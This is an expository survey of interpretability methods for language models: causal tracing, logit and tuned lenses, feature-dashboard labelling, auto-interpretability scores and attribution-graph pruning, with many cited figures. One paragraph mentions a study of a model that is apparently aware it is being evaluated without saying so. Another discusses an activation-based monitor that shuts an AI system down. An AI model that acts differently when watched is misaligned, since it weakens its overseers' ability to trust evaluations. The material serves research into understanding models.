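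The search for a steering layer can also be large. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scans every layer, takes a nine-layer window around the best one, and tries eight steering strengths at each layer, for 72 combinations after the initial scan. The researchers run this search on a validation split, which a search this large requires. Because they build the window around a single peak, they never examine a second one elsewhere in the network.

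The best layer for a probe may not be the best one for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the two separately. For the probe, the researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. They picked the earliest layer with the highest score and did not use the evaluation sets to choose it.

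### Causal tracing

A probe shows where a researcher can read information, whereas causal tracing tests which activations affect the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to ask where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
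2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back a saved activation at one token and one layer.

The effect of the activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 percentage points.

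The residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added, so this result does not identify the component that supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues tried restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer at a time, but the effects were "generally negligible". They then restored ten consecutive MLP outputs together, from four layers before the plotted layer to five layers after it. The average effect peaked at 6.6 points in the window labelled layer 17, but that is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

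*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used ten-layer windows on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, so each full window covered more than a third of the network.

### What a window does to a curve

Suppose the effects of seven consecutive layers are 0, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 and 0. Averaging each of the middle five with its two neighbours gives 2, 2, 4, 2 and 2, so the peak falls on the fourth layer, which has no effect. A window can also widen a peak. If only layer 16's MLP mattered, Meng and colleagues' ten-layer window would raise the curve at every point from layer 11 to layer 20.

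Windows are shorter at the ends of a network because there are no more layers to include. In one study of a 48-layer network, the windows contained six layers at the start of the curve and five at the end. Even if all 48 layers contributed equally, the curve would be about half as high at the ends as in the middle.

Restoring ten layers at once is a different experiment from restoring each layer alone, and its effect can exceed the sum of the ten separate effects. Smoothing a brain scan is similar, but it only averages existing measurements. Brain imagers smooth scans partly to compare people whose brains don't line up exactly, and this can merge two active areas into one.

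Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much restoring neighbouring MLPs together raises the peak in GPT-2 XL. For comparison, they restored the MLPs one at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring layers, which smooths the curve without joint restoration. Under Meng and colleagues' original settings, joint restoration produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

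Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the difference. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone. Either way, the measurement applies to the whole window. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. Meng and colleagues found small individual effects, so their use of windows was reasonable, as long as the peak isn't taken to locate a single layer.

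### Noise, metrics and wording

The type of corruption changed the results even more than the window size did. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 was no longer noticeable. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

Noise can exaggerate a peak, possibly because it pushes the model into states it never encountered in training. Meng and colleagues found their results robust to changes in the corruption, but they tested only other forms of noise and noise on additional tokens. But when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, noise produced the weaker peak, and replacing the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly.

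The choice of metric can change which word appears to have the effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. They measured it both by the probability of the right answer and by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers.

| Corruption | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by probability | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by logit difference |
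|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token therefore mattered more by one metric and less by the other. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to nearly zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

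*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeats Meng and colleagues' calculation with their suggested settings and finds a less stable pattern. The MLP effects were strongest at layers 30 to 35, compared with layer 17 in Meng and colleagues' results, and the attention effects were strongest around layer 25, compared with layer 32.

The traced layer can also depend on how the researcher phrases the fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 16, 12 and 20, and two prompts about the Space Needle led to layers 18 and 14. These few examples don't show how common such shifts are. Further training can move the peak too. *Moir* (2026) reports that it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

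### Does the traced layer show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of a single MLP, using a method called ROME. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of the facts traced to layers such as 1 to 3 and 16 to 20, which are outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, but edits inside that range still worked.

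For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% partly reflects how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had very little variation left to explain. Stronger evidence comes from variants of the task, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and from other editing methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

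Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. For the same reason, a successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), later work has confirmed the weak relationship in more models. There are exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream. These correlations are an easier test than Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact comparison because they compare whole layer curves, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly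 just because both rise and fall in the same part of the network.

### Reading a prediction from each layer

A model normally turns only its final activations into a prediction. It normalizes them and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The results for GPT-2 often went from nonsense or simple guesses in the early layers to something close to the final prediction well before the last layer. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations.

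The logit lens works only if early layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that they often don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a correction to each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to make the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On the same text, this produced readable predictions at much earlier layers.

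The choice of lens can change the layer at which an answer seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant steps only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows them starting at layer 3.

The size of the shift also depends on what counts as an appearance. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports for what share of tokens each lens's top prediction was correct at each layer of a 12-layer model, so a reader can find the first layer at which a lens reaches a given accuracy.

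| Accuracy required | First layer, logit lens | First layer, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 7 |
| 30% | 10 | 9 |

With a 10% threshold, the tuned lens places the ability four layers earlier, but with the higher thresholds the difference is only one layer. For some questions the lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds no sign that switching to a tuned lens changed its layer results much, although this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts.

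Recording the first layer at which a token passes a threshold can also make an answer seem to appear earlier than it does. Suppose a token has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten at each of 20 layers for reasons unrelated to the answer. If the layers were independent, it would have about an 18% chance of landing there at least once. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measured the first crossing for several thresholds, then repeated the analysis with the last crossing and found a similar pattern.

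A lens that shows the answer at an earlier layer is not necessarily more accurate. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can pick up information that merely correlates with the answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a criticism that, when a problem requires intermediate steps the model doesn't write out, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the final answer. However, Belrose and colleagues found that the directions the lens relied on most also tended to have a large influence on the model's own output.

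Training can also lead a lens to predict common words when activations contain little information about the next word, because that is the best way to match the model's final output. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. They concluded that the model begins with guesses based on word frequency, but the guesses could come partly from the lens if early activations contain little information about the next word.

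Their claim about multiple-choice questions has better support. The tuned lens suggested that the model first narrows its predictions to the valid options and then chooses between them. To test this without the lens, they copied activations from a sentiment task into a run on a question with options A to D. Copying at early layers still produced one of the four letters, while later layers produced "positive" or "negative". The change happened at about the depth the lens had indicated.

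The newer Jacobian lens replaces the trained correction with an estimate of how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. It is meant to show which words the activations push the model towards saying, now or later. Barez and colleagues report that it works best from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the output.

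It is unclear how well this carries over to other models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates the core claims on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the published range to fix its layers in advance. It averaged each of 22 Jacobian-lens readings over layers 24 to 58 and tested whether the average predicted the model's behaviour. Since the range came from earlier work, it could not have been adjusted to fit the paper's labels, although it may not be the best range for the paper's model. With 22 readings to choose from, the best reading's result could still be inflated.

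## Top-activating examples and feature labels

Researchers usually label a unit by reading the texts that activate it most. The label can fit those texts but be wrong about most of the unit's other activity, and automated scoring often doesn't detect the mistake because it tests the label on similar examples.

### The feature dashboard

A feature dashboard is a page that summarizes one unit, usually an SAE latent. It typically has a histogram of the unit's non-zero activations, the texts or images that activate it most, and a short label written by a person or a language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their figures show examples from the 20 texts that activate each latent most, with tokens shaded from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest).

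The histogram shows how rare strong activations are, but the list of examples beside it does not. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper, suggests printing the share of activations that each group of examples represents, such as "0.4% of activations".

### Twenty examples out of 100,000

Suppose a latent is active on 100,000 tokens of a corpus, and its dashboard shows 20 examples, each centred on one active token. The examples cover 0.02% of the latent's activity. They can easily share a theme that the rest lacks:

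| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Share of tokens in legal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 500 | 9 | 98% |
| 4 to 8 | 4,500 | 5.5 | 60% |
| 0 to 4 | 95,000 | 1 | 10% |

The top 20 examples all come from the first row, so a reader will probably see 19 or 20 contracts and label the latent "legal contracts". But only about 13% of the active tokens are in contracts, so a random sample of 20 active tokens would include two or three from contracts on average.

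If 20 random examples all fitted the label, a reader could also be 95% confident that at least 86% of the latent's activity fitted it. Twenty top examples don't support any such estimate for the other 99.98% of the activity.

### A BERT neuron with several meanings

The theme of the top examples can also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 activations for a marker token at the start, and called each of the 768 dimensions a neuron.

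Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia samples, they began with dates and described historical events, and in the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear label, but no label fitted all three.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set.

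| Sentences shown | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

The top-activating sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, shared patterns as often as those for a single neuron. Nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a coherent list of top examples is poor evidence that a unit is special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

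Bolukbasi and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction would come from a different region in each collection. In support of this, a simple classifier could identify the source collection of most sentences from their activations.

That explains why the patterns change, but not why they appear at all. The researchers suspected that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in any direction are often similar neighbours. They measured how closely the similarities among the top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 where people had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, but both values are small, and the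 difference was not significant in either Wikipedia sample on its own.

The third explanation was that people see patterns that aren't there. The number of patterns reported per direction did vary widely between annotators, from 0.56 for one person to 1.6 for another.

A few unusual sentences also fill many of the lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of that collection's top activations. But dropping these sentences, or even the furthest 10%, did not remove the illusion.

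Some of BERT's directions have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether each of 915 tokens became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose through five levels. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. Searching one collection therefore made consistent directions look more than ten times as common as they were.

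*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion. Each neuron predicts a particular next token, and its top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This helps check whether a neuron's theme depends on one source, but it covers only the strongest activations. The paper leaves weaker ones to future work.

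### Two cut-offs in Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels units in image networks by comparing where each unit is active with pixels that people have marked as showing a dog, the sky or some other concept. The labels therefore don't rely on a person's impression of the top-activating images.

The first cut-off is a quantile of the unit's activations. Pixels above it count as active and all others as inactive. The second applies to the overlap between the active pixels, A, and the pixels that show the concept, C:

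overlap = (pixels in both A and C) / (pixels in A or C or both)

If the best-matching concept passes this second cut-off, the unit counts as a detector for it.

Changing either cut-off can change the label. Suppose a collection has a million pixels, and 20,000 of them show dogs. With the activation cut-off at the top 0.5%, a unit has 5,000 active pixels. If 4,000 of these show dogs, the overlap is 4,000/21,000, or 0.19. With the cut-off at the top 5%, the unit has 50,000 active pixels. If 8,000 of these show dogs, the overlap falls to 8,000/62,000, or 0.13. A researcher who requires an overlap of at least 0.15 would call the unit a dog detector only in the first case.

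A lenient overlap cut-off accepts weak matches. At 0.04, a unit with 5,000 active pixels can be labelled a "dog detector" with only 962 of them on dogs and the other 81% elsewhere. The same cut-off can be too strict for large concepts. If the sky fills 200,000 pixels, a unit with 5,000 active pixels can't have an overlap score above 0.025, even if all of them show sky.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a similar masking method for language, in which Mu and Andreas (2020) marked each neuron as on or off at a threshold, then looked for combinations of concepts that matched the result.

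Later work on language models included the weaker activations that such masks discard. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) plotted which tokens activate one dimension of the residual stream at each strength. Apostrophes accounted for a large share of its strongest activations but very few of its moderate and weak ones. For one of the paper's SAE latents, most activations at every strength were on apostrophes, and the weaker exceptions were mostly on similar tokens, such as other punctuation. The top examples alone would have made the dimension and the latent look more alike than they were.

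### How a score depends on its examples

An auto-interpretability score is supposed to catch labels that fit only the top examples. Whether it does depends on the texts used for the test. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure from OpenAI:

1. They measured a latent's activations on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations and showed five of them to GPT-4, which wrote a description.
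3. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the activation of every token in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. The correlation between the predicted and real activations was the score.

Top-and-random scoring tests a feature's description on a mix of top-activating and random text fragments. A description can score well by separating very strong activations from zeros, even if it fails on those in between. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only random fragments, and the scores were much lower. The SAE latents still scored higher than alternatives such as single neurons and random directions, especially in the early layers.

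The scores may be lower because the descriptions fit the strongest activations better than the others. But a handful of random fragments also contains few strong activations, so even a good description has little to predict. Cunningham and colleagues expected random-only scores to be too low for this reason. Neither kind of score reliably measures how much of a latent's activity its label explains. The comparison between methods is more convincing because both kinds of score gave the same result. An earlier forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, also plotted top-only scores, which lets readers see how much the choice of score matters.

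The contract latent shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a language model applies the label "legal contracts" perfectly in a test with 50 excerpts that activate the latent and 50 that don't, and 1% of inactive excerpts come from contracts.

| How the researcher draws the 50 active excerpts | Share from contracts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest activations | 98% | 0.99 |
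| Equally from the three activation ranges | 56% | 0.78 |
| In proportion to activation strength | 23% | 0.61 |
| At random | 13% | 0.56 |

A coin toss would score 0.50. The same label for the same latent can therefore look almost perfect or almost worthless.

### What precision and recall miss

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a classifier that should separate active from inactive texts. Two measures describe such a classifier:

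- Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent.
- Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label.

Precision doesn't measure activity outside the label, so a label for one rare kind of text can have perfect precision even if the latent is also active on a hundred other kinds. Recall doesn't count texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive, so the useless label "English text" would have nearly perfect recall for most latents trained on English. Neither measure accounts for activation strength.

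Precision also depends on the mix of active and inactive excerpts in the test. In the test with top examples, the contract label has a precision of 99%, because it fits 98% of the active excerpts and only 1% of the inactive ones. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, however, the label would fit about 999,000 inactive tokens and only 12,690 active ones. Precision over the whole corpus is therefore only about 1.3%, so nearly every prediction that the latent will fire would be wrong. According to Paulo and colleagues, SAE latents are active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts is very different from ordinary text.

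Detection and fuzzing are two tests of a label that can expose different faults. Detection is the guessing test described earlier, applied to whole texts. In fuzzing, a language model uses the label to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a text. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when it means a river bank. The label "the word 'bank'" gives the right word but omits the context, so it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

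A label also depends on the examples used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but did not capture the rest. Labels based on examples from each tenth of the activation range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean anything. A broad label may accurately describe a latent that responds to many things, so a narrower one isn't automatically better.

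The share of latents that researchers can label depends on which texts they use and how long the pieces are. In one large SAE, 15% of the latents never fired on ten million tokens of web text cut into 256-token pieces. The share was 5% with 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the SAE, and 1% with 256-token pieces of text closer to the training data.

### Sampling the whole range

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one when a reader looks only at the top examples. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them.

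One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores ran up to 14 and reflected how confident, consistent and specific an interpretation was. The median was 12 for latents' intervals and 0 for neurons' intervals, because the scorer usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. Intervals with stronger activation fitted the interpretations better, but the large gap between latents and neurons was not limited to the strongest intervals.

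Equal intervals still favour strong activations. For the contract latent, two examples from each of ten equal intervals would give 12 examples with activations above 4, although only 5% of its active tokens are that strong. Sampling by quantiles, which puts the same number of tokens in each group, tends to miss the strongest activations. Five examples from each quarter of the contract latent's tokens would have only about a 10% chance of including any activation above 8. A dashboard can avoid both problems by using equal intervals and printing how many tokens each contains.

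Bricken and colleagues also directly measured one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Arabic's share was 25% among tokens that barely activated it and 98% among those with activations above 5. The weak activations were much less specific, but Arabic was still about 190 times as common among them as in the training data overall. The researchers chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to identify by computer, which made the latent's meaning easy to test, so it is not typical.

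For more abstract latents, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and Claude rated these lower.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling this latent "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". It estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations and that the median activation is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues agree that specificity falls at weak activations, but the two sides disagree about how much that matters.

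### Do strong activations matter most?

The main defence of labelling a latent by its strongest activations is that these have the largest effect on the network's output. In the one-layer network that Bricken and colleagues studied, this argument is nearly a proof. Each latent contributes its activation times a fixed direction, and the next-token scores depend almost linearly on the sum of these contributions, so doubling a latent's activation roughly doubles its effect. Bricken and colleagues admit they have no "watertight argument" for deeper networks, because later layers can respond nonlinearly.

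Their experiments support the defence for the Arabic latent. Removing the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic text, and the effect was larger where the latent was more active. The effect was still present where the latent was about half as active as in the top examples, so moderate activations mattered too.

Templeton and colleagues add that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They also showed that raising a latent can change the output in the way its label suggests. Claude began to describe itself as the bridge when they set the Golden Gate latent to ten times its normal maximum. This is good evidence about what very strong activations do, but not about what weak ones do, because the intervention replaced them.

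Weak activations can also add up. A commenter on the critique proposes weighting each activation by its strength and calculating what share of the total fits the label. Bricken and colleagues plotted this for the Arabic latent and found that Arabic text accounted for most of the total. For the contract latent, the weighted share would be only 23%, because the 95,000 weakest activations account for 76% of the total. The defence therefore has to be checked for each latent, and even the weighted share is only a rough guide to influence in a deep network.

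How much weak activations matter also depends on what the latent is used for. The critique gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" latent fires. If most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with errors, most shutdowns will be false alarms, even if those activations barely affect the output. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

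### Recent practice

*DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four activation-strength quantiles rather than only the top-activating examples. It also collects three independently written explanations of each latent and gives each explanation three scores, so readers can see whether a result depends on one explanation or one test.

Other studies choose units at random, which prevents researchers from showing only the ones that are easy to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which only eight neurons per layer are active on each token. GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 random neurons from their top examples, but the researchers scored the labels using active examples sampled in proportion to activation strength. The average score was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

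The researchers also made dashboards for 20 random neurons, with examples at several activation strengths, and judged that all 20 responded to a recognizable concept. By the earlier calculation, this suggests at least 86% of the model's neurons would look interpretable to the same judges. The model was trained only on simple children's stories, so the figure may not apply to larger models.

Strong activations remain easier to interpret in these newer tests. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests, without using a label, whether some of a latent's examples are enough to recognize others. One version, which compares examples with a small text-embedding model, scored close to chance (0.5) for most tenths of the activation range but 0.64 to 0.70 for the strongest tenth. The method may be partly responsible for the low scores, since its results correlated with human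 judgements at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.84 for a version that used a language model to spot the odd one out.

Randomly sampling examples also adds noise to detection scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When new activating examples were drawn from the same corpus, stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores for one model and 7% for the other. When the explanations were reworded but the examples stayed the same, the shares were 82% and 93%. The choice of examples affected a latent's score far more than the wording of its label.

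On one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code, but the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. With 250 latents, two random lists of ten share 0.4 latents on average. A figure of the "ten most interpretable latents" from one draw could therefore share almost no latents with the same figure made from a second draw.

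A score can legitimately change with the corpus, because a latent that responds to code will have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found similarly poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less plausible. Differences between types of SAE were small by comparison, so a slightly higher score reported for a new type may be due to the choice of examples.

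Repeatedly resampling the excerpts shows how much of a difference between sets is noise. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) measures how often a latent's best-scoring explanation changes between two sets of excerpts. It then splits each set in half 2,000 times and measures how often the best-scoring explanation differs between the halves. If it differs as often between halves as between the two sets, sampling alone could account for the change between sets.

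## Pruned circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think carries out a particular task. A circuit diagram shows it as a graph, where the nodes are components such as attention heads, MLPs or latents, and the edges are the connections through which one component affects another. The full graph of even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that seem to matter least. Different pruning rules can produce different explanations of the same behaviour. Even without pruning errors, several circuits can explain a behaviour equally well.

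### From scores to a diagram

To make a circuit diagram, researchers score every node or edge by its effect on the output, drop those below a threshold, merge some of the remaining nodes by hand, and draw the result.

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Five connections push the model towards that answer, and its three Texas latents get all their input from the word "Dallas".

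| Source of the connection to "Austin" | Share of the total push | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas", directly | 0.30 | kept | kept |
| Texas latent 1 | 0.18 | dropped | kept |
| Texas latent 2 | 0.18 | dropped | kept |
| Texas latent 3 | 0.18 | dropped | kept |
| "capital" | 0.16 | dropped | dropped |

At a threshold of 0.25, the diagram has a single arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the model seems to have memorized a link between the two cities. At a threshold of 0.17, the Texas latents appear too. If a researcher merges them into one "Texas" box, the box has a share of 0.54, and the model now seems mainly to work out the state first. Both diagrams omit "capital", so neither shows why the model names Austin rather than Houston.

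The result also depends on the order of the steps and the size of the dictionary. If the researcher had merged the Texas latents before pruning, the box would have passed both thresholds. If a larger dictionary had split Texas into ten latents with a share of 0.054 each, all ten would have failed both.

### Anthropic's pruning rule

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE but predicts the MLPs' outputs, and each latent can contribute to the output of every later layer. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement preserved the most likely next token on only 50% of a varied set of test prompts.

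For each graph, the researchers therefore add the missing part of the activations back as "error nodes" and hold the attention weights at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

An edge's weight is the source latent's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The researchers then prune the graph in four steps:

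1. They take the absolute value of every weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix A.
2. They add up the influence along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. They rank the nodes by their influence on the model's likely next tokens and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it.
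4. They rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

Because of the absolute values, a latent that pushes strongly against the answer ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly for it.

Ameisen and colleagues chose their pruning thresholds by hand to keep the important paths in a readable graph, and they call the thresholds "arbitrary". Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. They report results for four node thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, treating input from error nodes and pruned nodes as unaccounted for.

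| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 90% to the default removes 82 of the 137 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.13. Each removed node matters little, but together the 82 account for a noticeable part of the computation.

The size of a pruned graph also depends on how evenly influence is spread. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same two thresholds to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images from text. Graphs for latents in the text part of the model were smaller than those for the image part before pruning but larger afterward, with a median of 493 nodes against 310. A few image latents carried much of the influence, so fewer nodes were enough to reach 80%.

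The type of transcoder can change the apparent number of steps. For one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer. The average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. In another case, the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the original model takes.

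### What the published graphs leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further back. In one example, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for making these graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and replacement scores of about 0.8. The replacement score is stricter because it credits only paths that lead all the way back to the prompt. Both scores measure how much the transcoder captures, not whether people have labelled or grouped the latents correctly.

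Attribution graphs also omit how attention weights are computed, because they hold those weights fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention weights.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and state that the published examples are successes. Readers therefore can't use these examples to judge how often the method works or to conclude that the model's computations are usually this tidy.

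The researchers also edited the published graphs. They tagged some key nodes to keep pruning from removing them, so a node's presence doesn't show that it passed the threshold. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token. This makes the graph easier to read, but a reader can no longer count the errors or see which layers they came from.

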